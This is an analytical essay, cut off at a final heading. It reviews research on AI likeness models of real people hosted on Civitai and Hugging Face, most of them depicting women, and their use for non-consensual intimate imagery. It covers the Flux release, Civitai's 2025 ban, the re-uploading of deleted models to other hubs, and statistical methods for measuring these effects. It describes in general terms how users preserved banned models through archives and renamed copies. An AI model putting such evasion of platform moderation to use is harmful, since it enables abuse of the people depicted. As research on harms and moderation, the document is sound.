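NCMEC and the IWF can rarely tell which model produced an image. Researchers who study likeness models of adults have instead counted the models, because Civitai publishes a record for each one. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 likeness models on the site at the end of 2024. They also found that uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator. Because the release date is known, the jump offers a rare chance to study the effect of a release, although other things changed on the site in the same month.

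### 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity"

People who upload models to Civitai can tag them. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute used the site's public API to collect every model tagged "Celebrity." An initial check suggested that nearly all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people, so the researchers counted every model with the tag as a likeness model. They found 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Four fifths of the models were LoRAs.

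The uploads came from 2,804 accounts, an average of about 12 models each, but half of the accounts had posted only one model and one had posted 975. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, mostly actors and musicians. Not everyone depicted was famous. More than 1,000 models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

A count that relies on uploaders' tags will miss some models and wrongly include others. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, instead counted models with the "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records. In January 2025, 33,804 add-on models had this flag, or 15 percent of all add-ons on the site. That is within 2 percent of the Oxford total, so a gross error in either count is unlikely. But both teams queried the same site within weeks of each other, and neither reports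 how many models had both the tag and the flag, so they could have missed many of the same models.

A later figure suggests that the Oxford count missed some models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Wagner and Cetinic's data show that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models after it banned them in May 2025. Users were uploading almost 2,400 a month in December 2024, and at that rate the Oxford total would have reached about 46,000 by the ban. The remaining difference could come from untagged models or from faster uploading in early 2025.

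The study's best-known percentage, that 96 percent of likeness models target women, comes from a second, smaller dataset. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Flux," "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in their names. They excluded copies of the base models and any model with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai or 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. On Civitai, they kept only LoRAs. They labeled the remaining 15,349 models by hand, using names and descriptions. Of the 2,081 they judged to be likeness models, 2,006 depicted women.

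That sample leaves out unpopular models and those whose names don't mention the base model, so the percentage may not hold exactly for all 34,439. But the tags in the larger dataset show a similar pattern, with 6,883 models tagged "female" and 99 tagged "male."

### Signs of sexual use

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they could not observe what the models produced or count NCII. Instead, they looked for signs of sexual intent in the metadata. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent had the tag "sexy," 0.2 percent "nude" and 0.1 percent "nsfw." Another tag, on 2,975 models, identified the person depicted as a pornographic performer.

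These percentages could be too high or too low. At the time, Civitai allowed likeness models but prohibited sexual images of real people, so an uploader who intended a model for NCII had good reason not to advertise it. But someone might also tag a model "sexy" because of a swimsuit picture, and some uploaders mention pornography in their descriptions to discourage it. In the hand-labeled dataset, 257 likeness models also counted as sexual, but the labeling rules put every model of an adult performer in that category, so the number mostly reflects the occupations of the people depicted.

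The press release for the study, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), claims that the data "point towards a rapid increase" in AI-generated NCII. The evidence shows a rapid increase only in tools that can make NCII, and the paper acknowledges that statistics on NCII cannot be obtained from these platforms. More tools probably led to more abuse, but the abuse could have grown much faster or slower than the number of tools.

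### The August 2024 jump

Economists would call the release of Flux a natural experiment because it changed conditions at a known time and was outside the researchers' control. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that it "may have ushered in a new era" for people making likeness models. Flux produced better images than earlier open models, and they argue that its design made customization cheaper. They also point out that monthly uploads of "Celebrity" models rose substantially in August, and that likeness models made up a much larger share of Flux LoRAs than of Stable Diffusion LoRAs. Likeness models were 44.3 percent of the Flux LoRAs uploaded in December 2024.

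| LoRAs in the hand-labeled Civitai sample | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Likeness models | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Downloads of likeness models | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Downloads per likeness model | 950 | 665 |
| Downloads per other model | 1,300 | 1,367 |
| Longest possible time on the site | about two years | about five months |

The August jump might reflect growth across the whole site. Wagner and Cetinic counted the images users posted to Civitai each month, and the total rose 12.5 percent from July to August, the slowest monthly growth of 2024 up to that point. If uploads of likeness models rose by much more than that, general growth does not explain the jump. Hawkins and colleagues show the jump in a chart and call it substantial, but they don't give its size.

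The site's growth better explains the level at the end of the year. Users posted 57 percent more images in December than in July. If likeness uploads had grown at the same rate, December's 2,400 would correspond to about 1,520 in July. A July figure near that would mean that likeness uploads grew no faster than the site over those five months. The total number of LoRAs uploaded each month would be a better basis for this comparison than the number of images.

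Civitai's promotion of Flux is another possible cause. On August 22, Civitai (2024) announced a contest for the best Flux LoRAs and a tool for training them on its site, so users no longer needed a powerful computer of their own. An estimate of the release's uplift should include the tool's effect, because Civitai built the tool on the published weights. But that effect would come partly from Civitai's decision to offer the tool, and a rule for hubs like Civitai could have prevented it without restricting the release.

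The contest also makes the December share harder to interpret. Entries had to be free of sexual content and fit one of five categories, so the contest may have led people to upload many other kinds of Flux LoRA in the first weeks. After it ended, the share of likeness models could have risen even if the number uploaded each month stayed the same.

Novelty could also have caused a jump. When a new base model appears, hobbyists often want to redo old projects on it. An uploader who had kept the photographs used to train earlier models could retrain each one on Flux, which would add files without adding new targets. Since one account posted 975 models, a handful of people doing this could noticeably raise a monthly total. But the effect of novelty should fade, and uploads were still high in December, when the likeness share of Flux LoRAs was also at its peak. Novelty alone is therefore a poor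 explanation for the whole period.

Some Flux models will have replaced Stable Diffusion models that their creators would otherwise have made. A LoRA works only with its own base model, so anyone who switched to Flux had to make new files. But the "Celebrity" count, which covers all base models, jumped. It would have stayed flat if Flux uploads had only replaced Stable Diffusion uploads, so some of the uploads were additional. These could still have been new models of people whom older models already depicted.

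The comparison of 35 percent with 11 percent is weaker evidence than the jump. It compares the first five months of Flux with two years of Stable Diffusion, during which the site and its users changed a great deal. The researchers' selection of models may have widened the gap further, because uploaders had less reason to put "SD" in a model's name before Flux arrived. The table's two columns together contain 1,884 likeness models, or about 7 percent of the 27,549 LoRAs tagged "Celebrity," so most likeness LoRAs are in neither column.

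The 250-download minimum could also have distorted the December share, because a LoRA uploaded that month had only weeks to reach it. The share will look too high if likeness models collect downloads faster than other LoRAs, and too low if they collect them more slowly.

Flux probably increased the number of likeness models people uploaded in late 2024. The timing fits, and image posting grew too slowly to explain a large one-month jump. But the published figures do not show whether the increase was 10% or 100%.

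### A fairer comparison

A fairer comparison would take the LoRAs uploaded between August and December 2024 and compare the share depicting real people among those made for Stable Diffusion with the share among those made for Flux. Using the same months would remove the effects of site growth and changing tastes, but the result could still be skewed if people who make likeness models switched to Flux sooner than other users. Comparing each family's first five months on the site would account for the difference in age but reintroduce the difference in period.

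Neither version would show whether Flux increased the total. The best measure of that is probably the number of people who get their first likeness model each month, across all base models. Retraining an old subject on Flux would not raise this count. Wagner and Cetinic have done much of the necessary work. They had three language models identify the person behind each likeness model and kept a name only if at least two agreed. After merging duplicates, they had 8,243 people, compared with 33,804 files. Some of the difference comes from files they discarded as uncertain, but many people must have had several models.

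An analyst could then use LoRAs of fictional characters as a control, since many of the same users make them with the same tools. In an invented example, the number of newly depicted real people rises from 600 a month before August to 900 afterward, a 50 percent increase, while the number of new fictional characters rises from 4,000 to 5,600, a 40 percent increase. Dividing 1.5 by 1.4 gives about 1.07, so the number of real people rose only about 7 percent relative to the number of fictional characters.

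That result would exclude the effects of site growth, general enthusiasm for training LoRAs, and any boost that Flux gave to LoRAs of every kind. The 7 percent would therefore show only how much more Flux increased LoRAs of real people than other LoRAs. To estimate the whole effect, the analyst would have to project the trend before August into the autumn and compare it with what happened. Both calculations seem possible with Wagner and Cetinic's records of 231,252 models, which include publication dates, base models and the person-of-interest flag. Other researchers can request these records.

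Even a good estimate would measure only the uplift from Flux in a world that already had Stable Diffusion. It would be little help in estimating the effect of open image models as a whole, because the first "Celebrity" model appeared on Civitai in November 2022, 21 months before Flux.

### What fifteen million downloads could mean

The 14.9 million downloads in the Oxford study could represent 3 million people who took about five models each, or 10,000 collectors who took about 1,500 each. The number of potential abusers would be very different in each case, and a running total is not enough to tell the cases apart. Some of the downloads may have come from people backing up the site or from automated programs.

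The download total also doesn't show how many images each copy produced, if any. It omits some use, because Civitai users can run some models in an online generator without downloading them, and anyone with a copy can share it privately. The number of images made could therefore be higher or lower than the number of downloads.

Civitai also reports lifetime downloads while Hugging Face reports monthly ones, and the Oxford tables list the two side by side. For likeness models built on Flux, the figures are 721,705 on Civitai and 75,632 on Hugging Face, or about a tenth as many. But Flux had been available for only about five months, so Civitai averaged roughly 144,000 downloads a month, and Hugging Face's monthly figure was about half of that. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch may make Hugging Face's downloads look too low relative to Civitai's.

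Lifetime totals favor old models too. Most of the 30 most downloaded add-ons in Wagner and Cetinic's January 2025 list worked with an early version of Stable Diffusion. In the hand-labeled sample, likeness models averaged 950 downloads for Stable Diffusion and 665 for Flux, although the Flux models had been online for five months at most. Dividing downloads by age would put Flux far ahead, but that could also mislead, since a model may get most of its downloads soon after it appears. The fair measure would be downloads within a fixed period after upload, such as the first 30 days, which a single snapshot of lifetime totals does not provide.

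Comparing likeness models' share of uploads with their share of downloads doesn't depend on the age of the models in the same way. Likeness models made up 35 percent of the Flux LoRAs in the sample but only 21 percent of the downloads. For Stable Diffusion, the figures were 11 and 8.5 percent. The average likeness model therefore had fewer downloads than the average LoRA of another kind, perhaps because each one interests only people who want images of that person. This means that upload counts exaggerate how much of the site's activity involved likeness models. Even so, a single user of an unpopular model can harm a person depicted without consent.

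### Paid requests and public images

In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied what Civitai users request, rather than what model makers upload. Users can post "bounties," which offer the site's virtual currency to whoever makes the model or image they describe. The study covered 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 60 percent were for LoRAs and 30 percent for finished images. Nearly half of all the bounties involved sexual or other adult content, and by September 2024 such content made up more than half of weekly requests.

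The researchers found 323 requests for depictions of real people, 6.7 percent of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 of the 323 were openly for adult content. The true number is probably higher, because the language model that sorted the bounties rejected very explicit pictures. For bounties that Civitai had already rated as adult, the researchers could use the model only on titles and descriptions, so they could have missed a request with an innocent title and a revealing photograph of a real person. Someone who wanted NCII could also have posted an acceptable request for a likeness LoRA and made the sexual images later, in private.

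Real people account for 6.7 percent of bounties, compared with 15 percent of add-on models. The smaller share may not reflect weak demand, because nobody needs to pay for a model of a famous actress if several are free. Bounties measure the demand that existing models have not met. Civitai also prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, though some continued to appear. The ban was another change in the month Flux was released, but it affected too few requests to explain the jump in uploads. The site had received about 20 such requests a month, compared with well over 1,000 likeness models.

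The visible payments were small. Bounties paid an average of about $6, and Hawkins and colleagues found that all the likeness models together had earned roughly $1,500 in tips, or about four cents per model. At least for likeness models, these amounts are too low to support the financial part of Wagner and Cetinic's argument that Civitai's virtual currency rewards sensational content and drives the site toward harm. Status may matter more, since Civitai ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Some payments were also hidden, as Ghosh and colleagues found comments in which requesters discussed paying several people outside the bounty system.

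Wagner and Cetinic studied 40.6 million images that users posted publicly on Civitai between November 2022 and December 2024. The share rated NSFW rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 79.5 percent in June 2024, two months before Flux was released, and then stayed nearly flat, reaching 80 percent in December. From July to August 2024, the number of images with the mildest rating rose 28 percent, while the number of all other images rose 9 percent. Flux did not make Civitai's public images more sexual overall. But the site barred sexual images of real people, so an increase in NCII would not have appeared in this dataset unless users broke the rules.

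The 80 percent and the near half in the bounty study are not directly comparable because the studies define NSFW differently. Wagner and Cetinic count everything above the mildest rating as NSFW, including Civitai's equivalent of PG-13, which can mean revealing clothes or light gore. Ghosh and colleagues start one level higher, with partial nudity and adult themes. Much of the gap may come from this difference, so the figures don't show that users post far more sexual material than they request.

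The studies' findings are most consistent about who is depicted. Women are the subjects of 96 percent of the hand-labeled likeness models and 89 percent of the bounties for real people. In a sample of Civitai's public images, most of which do not depict anyone in particular, women outnumber men by about six to one. Actors are the most common targets in all three studies, partly because a researcher or a language model can recognize an actress but not a private person. The 8,243 people Wagner and Cetinic counted all have a public record, so the count excludes most of the classmates, colleagues and former partners whom someone might target.

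Evidence that people use shared models to make NCII has to come from outside Civitai. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a community on an anonymous message board that exchanges sexual images of real people and the models for making them. Of 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, 864 were LoRAs of a specific person. Nearly all of the sexual models came through one archive, and 99.6 percent of the models shared there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The mix of base models behind the shared fine-tunes was also similar to the mix that the researchers traced in images found online.

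This similarity does not confirm that people use the shared models to make such images, although the paper treats it as confirmation. A base model that is popular everywhere would be common in both groups even if the images came from different fine-tunes. Matching individual images to individual models would be much stronger evidence. Still, the archive's contents show that models from the public hubs reach people who make NCII. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 75 percent of requests for resources in the same kind of community were for tools that would let users generate images themselves.

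## Civitai's removal of real-person models in 2025

In May 2025, Civitai banned models and images of real people and began deleting them. If access to those models had been adding to the amount of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), losing that access should have reduced it. The base models stayed as available as before, so a good before-and-after measurement of NCII would isolate what Civitai contributed.

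Removing the models only partly reversed the effect of hosting them, because people who had already downloaded them could keep using them. By the end of 2024, users had downloaded Civitai's "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times. A fall in abuse after the ban would therefore understate how much the site had contributed over its lifetime, and even if abuse did not fall, hosting could still have contributed to it.

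### Payment companies and two policy changes

Civitai first tightened its rules on April 23, 2025. Under pressure from payment processors, it banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm. It also stopped letting people earn money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

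The changes did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai told users on May 19 it would stop taking cards on May 23. In answers to users' questions, Civitai said it would not reverse the new rules, because specialist payment processors had made them a condition of opening talks.

The full ban followed on May 22. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) said that the site would remove every model and image of a real person, including those of private individuals and fan art of film characters with a recognizable actor's face. Uploaders kept access to their own files for a short time. Civitai cited the demands of payment companies, the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate imagery signed that week. The payment companies best explain the timing, because Civitai said it had to finish the removals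 within the week to prepare for a new payment service. In contrast, Transformer's July article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly outlawed distributing tools for making such intimate imagery.

Comparing abuse in April with abuse in June would measure the effects of several changes at once. Civitai users could no longer use cards to buy the currency they spent on generating images there, and card payments did not return until October. Another hub, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A prominent forum for sexual deepfakes had closed in early May. April is also a poor baseline because Civitai had already made likeness models harder to find.

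### Re-uploads to Hugging Face

When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that it would significantly hamper the production of AI-generated NCII, "at least temporarily." Users had already begun organizing to save the models. By July, they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, and a chat group with hundreds of members was still looking for other models.

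The uploaders had given the copies uninformative names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. But the archivists had built a separate index, and 404 Media found the copies by looking up deleted models there, using a list from Wagner and Cetinic.

Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, so the re-uploads amount to at most a tenth of them. This fraction is a poor estimate of how many survived, because it omits copies on other sites, on private computers and on Hugging Face pages missing from the index. It also counts every model equally. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the re-uploads could account for most of the former downloads.

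Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A spokesperson told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked for reports of any. The guidelines prohibit sexual content made without consent but don't explicitly prohibit likeness models. After Transformer sent a list of URLs, Hugging Face removed only some of the models. It did not ban the most prolific uploaders, and Transformer soon found more of their models that were clearly meant for sexual deepfakes.

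A year later, Hugging Face still hosted many such models. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user with more than a dozen models meant for making nude images of people in and around politics. Most of the uploaders from the 2025 investigation still had accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. These articles are good evidence that Hugging Face did not search thoroughly for such models, but they cannot show whether the number it hosted rose or fell over the year.

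### The Monet study's 23,947 models

The broadest measurement of how models spread between hubs is a September 2026 study by Wang, Xu and Lin, in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs for image models whose descriptions advertised a harmful purpose. They counted a purpose as harmful if the rules of at least one of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it. The eighth, an archive that indexes models from other sites, publishes no rules.

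The researchers searched the hubs for 99 keywords and found 42,906 candidate models. They then used GPT-5 to classify each model from its description, tags and sample images. The first stage kept the 28,948 models that generated images from text, and the second sorted these by type of harm, identifying 23,947 as harmful. Two experts checked a random sample of 500 models at each stage. GPT-5 was 92 percent accurate at the first stage, with no false positives in the sample, and 90 percent accurate at the second. About 88 percent of the harm labels it assigned were correct, and it found about 94 percent of the labels that the experts assigned.

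These checks test only how models were sorted, so they would not catch models that the keyword search missed. A likeness model described only by an actress's name might match none of the keywords. Wang and colleagues therefore call their total a lower bound, but it could also be too high, because they counted every version of a model and every copy on another hub separately.

Only 935 of the models, or 4 percent, depict real people. About three quarters are for generating sexual content, much of which does not depict anyone real, and 38 percent are for generating images that infringe intellectual property, such as pictures of cartoon characters. The study is therefore mostly about material that Civitai's May ban did not cover.

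This matters for its two best-known percentages. The first is that 40.76 percent of the models are "mirrored" across hubs, based on 9,760 entries that a hub labels as copies. Of these, 8,318 are the archive's entries, all of which count as copies because the archive only lists models from elsewhere. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 entries (9 percent) are labeled as copies. Neither figure is the chance that a given model has a copy, because one model with three copies would add four entries to the sample, and three of them would count as mirrored.

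The second percentage, 11.99 percent, is the share of the archive's 8,318 entries that remained reachable after a ban. These 997 models, about 4 percent of the whole sample, all came from Civitai, which no longer had them. The share of banned models that survive would be more useful for judging a ban, but it can't be calculated without the total number of banned models, which the study does not have. If Civitai had removed 1,200 models of the kinds in the sample, the 997 survivors would be about 83 percent of them, compared with about 5 percent if it had removed 20,000.

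Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration after Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025. That month had the largest spike in new entries in their data. The archive accounted for 62 percent of the month's entries, and 79 percent of those appeared on April 24. The timing is probably not a coincidence, but the spike looks more like someone copying a large batch of models than like thousands of creators moving to another site. It also came a month before the ban on real people, so it is evidence of how users responded to the April rules rather than to the ban.

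The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This may not mean that the rules had little effect on uploading, because the researchers' data run to May 2026. If they counted only models still on Civitai when they collected the data, the April total would leave out any that the site had since deleted. The two totals would then show how many models survived moderation, and comparing them would not show how uploading changed.

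The study also tested whether the fine-tunes make more harmful images than the base models they derive from. The researchers gave 170 fine-tunes and 18 base models the same 34 harmful prompts, and an AI model scored the images from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Across all the prompts, the averages were almost the same, at 3.12 for the fine-tunes and 3.07 for the base models. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the fine-tunes averaged 3.42, or 3.49 when the prompts included the special words that some creators recommend. But the researchers compared these scores with the base models' average over all 34 prompts. Some kinds of prompt may produce more harmful images from any model, so part of the gap could come from the choice of prompts. The score also seems poorly suited to likeness models, because their harm lies in depicting an identifiable person.

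### Two studies of 4chan after the ban

Two studies of NCII communities on the message board 4chan provide evidence from after the ban. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers 41 days from late January to early March 2026, at least eight months after the ban. Of the sexual models that users shared through one archive, about 900 (63.0 percent) had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available to download.

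The percentage is high partly because the archive exists to preserve deleted models, and people have less reason to link to an archive when they can still get a model from Civitai or Hugging Face. The figure also counts links, including some from guides that list many models, so it could be high even if few people used them. It does show that this community could still easily get the deleted files.

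The same study examined the 24,105 images and videos themselves. The researchers used a commercial detector to estimate which base model had made each video and each image generated from scratch. They excluded 2,363 photographs that users had altered to make the person look undressed, because detectors often mistake these for real pictures. The detector attributed 36 percent of the celebrity images made from scratch to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, compared with 18 percent of such images of other people. The researchers explain this difference by the many SDXL fine-tunes that depict particular celebrities. If they are right, people were still using likeness models long after Civitai removed them. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the detector did not identify the fine-tunes.

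The study also reports that 56 percent of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, and describes this as a shift from the 4.7 percent found in earlier research. The ban could have contributed by making celebrity models harder to find. But much of the earlier research covered hubs where creators mostly published celebrity models and a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, so the difference may come from where the researchers looked. The 56 percent figure is also uncertain, because the system that sorted celebrities from other people was 88 percent accurate on a test of 100 images. If all its errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 44 percent or as high as 68 percent.

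*It Takes a Forum* covers a period closer to the ban. It uses 282,154 posts collected from another part of 4chan between June 9 and November 21, 2025, and reports a brief rise in mentions of models, guides and other resources in July and August. The paper suggests that sharing may have moved to 4chan after Civitai's removals.

The data begin more than two weeks after the ban, so there is no earlier level for comparison. They also cover only 22 days of June. If the study's monthly chart shows plain totals, mentions would rise 41 percent from June to July even if users posted at a constant rate. This would not explain why mentions fell again after August. Displacement doesn't clearly explain the two-month delay either, since users were already archiving models in May. Hugging Face removed some models in July after press coverage, which could also have sent people looking for copies. The study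 does not test these explanations against each other.

One July post gives more direct evidence of disruption. A user complained that they could not find models of two celebrities, and said that people had been making new ones privately since the Civitai ban. The ban had made some models harder for this user to get and had led other people to make new models that would not appear in any hub's counts.

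### From surviving files to continued use

Most people who used a model may give up after a ban, even if its files survive. Before the ban, Civitai users could search for a name, look at sample images and sometimes generate new ones without downloading anything. Afterward, they had to learn that an archive existed, find a working copy of the model and run it on suitable hardware. Committed users can do this, but someone acting on impulse may not.

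*It Takes a Forum* offers some evidence that losing easy access matters. Users posted 17,702 requests for others to generate images, and the researchers found responses to only 62 of them, or 0.4 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because their software often failed to identify a post's purpose. Even so, people who could not make the images themselves seem to have had little success getting them from others on that part of 4chan. The guides circulating there linked to 156 likeness models of 141 women, far fewer than Civitai had offered. But an unanswered request does not mean that nobody made the image, because the user could also learn to make a model or pay a commercial service.

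Companies that run models for customers can restore the lost convenience. Wang and colleagues found that two such companies offered 3,930 of the harmful models in their study, including 1,517 that the researchers matched to archive entries. They don't report how many of these Civitai had banned, and the companies don't disclose how often customers use them.

Download counts are also inconclusive. Harmful models on the archive averaged 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of the archive's importance. But a few models dominate the average. The most popular model in the study has more than 19 million downloads, and it must be on the archive because all the harmful Civitai models together have about 16.5 million. An archive that copies a model's description may also copy its download count. If this one does, its totals include downloads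 from before a model left its original site and cannot show how many people used the archive afterward.

Neither 4chan study compares images from before and after the ban, but much of the method for doing so exists. A researcher could collect older threads from public archives, identify the AI-generated images as *From Celebrities to Anyone* did, and divide them by whether the person depicted had a model on Civitai before May 2025. Suppose images of people with models fell from 2,000 to 1,800 after the ban, while images of everyone else rose 20 percent, from 3,000 to 3,600. If the first group would also have grown 20 percent without the ban, to 2,400, then the ban reduced it by a quarter.

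As with the fictional characters in the Flux comparison, the second group would account for general growth. The result would still be wrong if the ban led users to target different people. Someone who could no longer find a model of an actress might use a photograph of a classmate instead, which would lower the first count and raise the second. The ban would then look effective even though users had made just as many images. The researcher would also need to report the total for both groups and check whether the same users had changed targets, which is difficult on a board where more than 95 percent of posts are anonymous.

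### What moderation counts measure

Hubs' own records might offer a simpler measure. Civitai reported some of its records to Thorn, a US child-safety nonprofit, under a voluntary commitment that several AI companies made in 2024. The table's totals are meant to be cumulative. Thorn (2025) notes that it did not verify the figures, which the companies supplied.

| Civitai's count since joining | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
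|---|---|---|---|
| Models optimized for AI-generated CSAM that it removed | 5 to 10 a month (estimate) | 183 | 258 |
| Attempts to upload such a model that it blocked | more than 400 | not reported | 380 |
| "Nudifying" services that it removed | not reported | 4 | 19 |
| Prompts that it flagged as violations | more than 120,000 | more than 252,000 | 338,292 |

Removals jumped in late 2024, probably because Civitai changed its enforcement. At 5 to 10 a month, it would have removed at most 60 models in its first six months, so reaching 183 by January required at least 40 a month. In October, Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024) noted that when Civitai discovered an abusive model, it did not check whether it was already hosting other copies. By January it was running a daily check, according to Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #3* (2025). Removals slowed to about 25 a month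 over the next three months, which may be because the first checks had cleared a backlog. It could also be that people uploaded fewer such models or got better at hiding them.

The reported total of blocked uploads fell from more than 400 to 380, which is impossible for a cumulative count. The later figure, from Thorn's annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), probably uses a different definition, because Civitai said in January that it was changing how it tracked these attempts. Blocked attempts are also a poor measure of how many people are involved, since one person trying to upload the same file ten times may be counted as ten attempts. The count also omits new abusive models that Civitai doesn't recognize.

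The definition of a removed model is unclear. The January report lists 198 models that Civitai took down because they could produce abusive images of children, 15 of which returned after modification. The remaining 183 equal the number that Civitai reported as "optimized" to produce CSAM. The two categories may therefore contain the same models, although capability is a much weaker criterion than optimization.

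These figures stop before the May ban and exclude ordinary likeness models of adults. If they had included those models and the period after the ban, the 50,000 or more deletions that followed it would have been nearly 200 times the 258 removals Civitai reported for the previous year. A chart of removals would have seemed to show a sharp increase in abuse when the site was hosting less of it.

Civitai also changed its detection tools in the same months as its rules. According to *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company's account of its moderation that year, in March Civitai added an AI system to scan generated images, in April it wrote several new content categories for payment processors, and in May it recruited users to rate images. Any of these changes could have increased removals even if people uploaded the same things as before.

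The difficulty at Hugging Face is that the company relies heavily on user reports. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's links to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, on 942 pages belonging to 424 accounts. Four fifths of the pages had a missing or empty description, so visitors would have had little reason to report them. Removals followed when journalists sent the company lists of page addresses. A rise in Hugging Face's removals in July 2025 would therefore largely reflect the work of two news outlets.

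The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to publish moderation figures and to submit the reasons for individual removals to a public database. These records could also show when a platform acted, under which rule, and whether software had found the content, but not how many abusive models the platform had missed.

Removal counts would be much more informative if hubs also reported each model's age at removal and regularly checked a random sample of hosted models. If most removed models were more than a year old, a rise in removals would point to a backlog, and if most were a few days old, it would point to new uploads or faster detection. A random sample would show what share of hosted models break the rules, regardless of how hard moderators had searched. When likeness models made up 15 percent of Civitai's add-ons, a sample of 1,000 would have estimated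 their share at between about 13 and 17 percent. Sampling would not work for the rarest models. Civitai removed 258 models optimized for CSAM in a year, from a site with more than 230,000 models, so even if all 258 had been online at once, a sample of 1,000 would have contained about one.

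## The closure of MrDeepfakes and a statistical test for displacement

MrDeepfakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes, closed seventeen days before Civitai banned models of real people. Its users had uploaded faked pornography, mostly of celebrities but sometimes of private people. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reported that the site's operators posted a notice on May 5, 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had cut them off, that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the reason for the shutdown was unknown.

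A week earlier, on April 28, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it, and did so on May 19. The criminal ban took effect that day, but platforms had another year to set up a removal process, as IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains.

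Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used the vote and the closure to test whether people stopped sharing sexual deepfakes or shared them elsewhere. They followed three other sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, and estimated how much activity each would have had without the two events. They found no sustained decline in activity overall, and several large increases, and concluded that the pressure had mainly moved activity between sites. They have good evidence against a large decline on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepfakes.

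### Building a comparison from other subforums

Their method, synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without an event when the event affects one place and no other place closely matches it. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, illustrates it with West Germany after reunification in 1990. No single country closely resembled West Germany, but a weighted average of five countries, with Austria at 42 percent and the United States at 22 percent, closely tracked West Germany's income per person in the decades before 1990. The same average after 1990 estimates what West Germans would have earned without reunification.

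In the deepfake study, the affected unit is a subforum for fakes, and the comparison units, or donors, are subforums for other kinds of pornography on the same site. The analyst first gives each donor a weight. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. In the simplest version, a computer searches for the weights that make the average of the donors match the fakes subforum as closely as possible in the weeks before the event. The analyst then keeps those weights fixed and applies them to the donors' activity after the event:

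projection(t) = w₁D₁(t) + w₂D₂(t) + … + w_J D_J(t)

effect(t) = A(t) − projection(t)

Here A(t) is the number of posts in the fakes subforum in week t, D₁(t) to D_J(t) are the numbers of posts in the J donors that week, and w₁ to w_J are the weights. In this invented example with two donors, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 exactly reproduce the fakes subforum's weekly post counts before the event.

| Week | Donor X | Donor Y | 0.7X + 0.3Y | Fakes subforum |
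|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 100 | 200 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 weeks before | 120 | 180 | 138 | 138 |
| 1 week before | 110 | 220 | 143 | 143 |
| 1 week after | 120 | 240 | 156 | 196 |

The estimated effect is 196 − 156, or 40 posts. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 53, because it would have included 13 posts of growth that also occurred among the donors.

Real donors never match perfectly, so some gap would appear after any date. To judge whether a gap is unusual, researchers run placebo tests. For each donor, they pretend the event happened to it, build a synthetic control from the other donors, and calculate the ratio of the squared prediction errors after the event to those before. If the fakes subforum has the largest ratio among 27 subforums, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is the chance that a subforum picked at random would rank first.

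### Results on three sites

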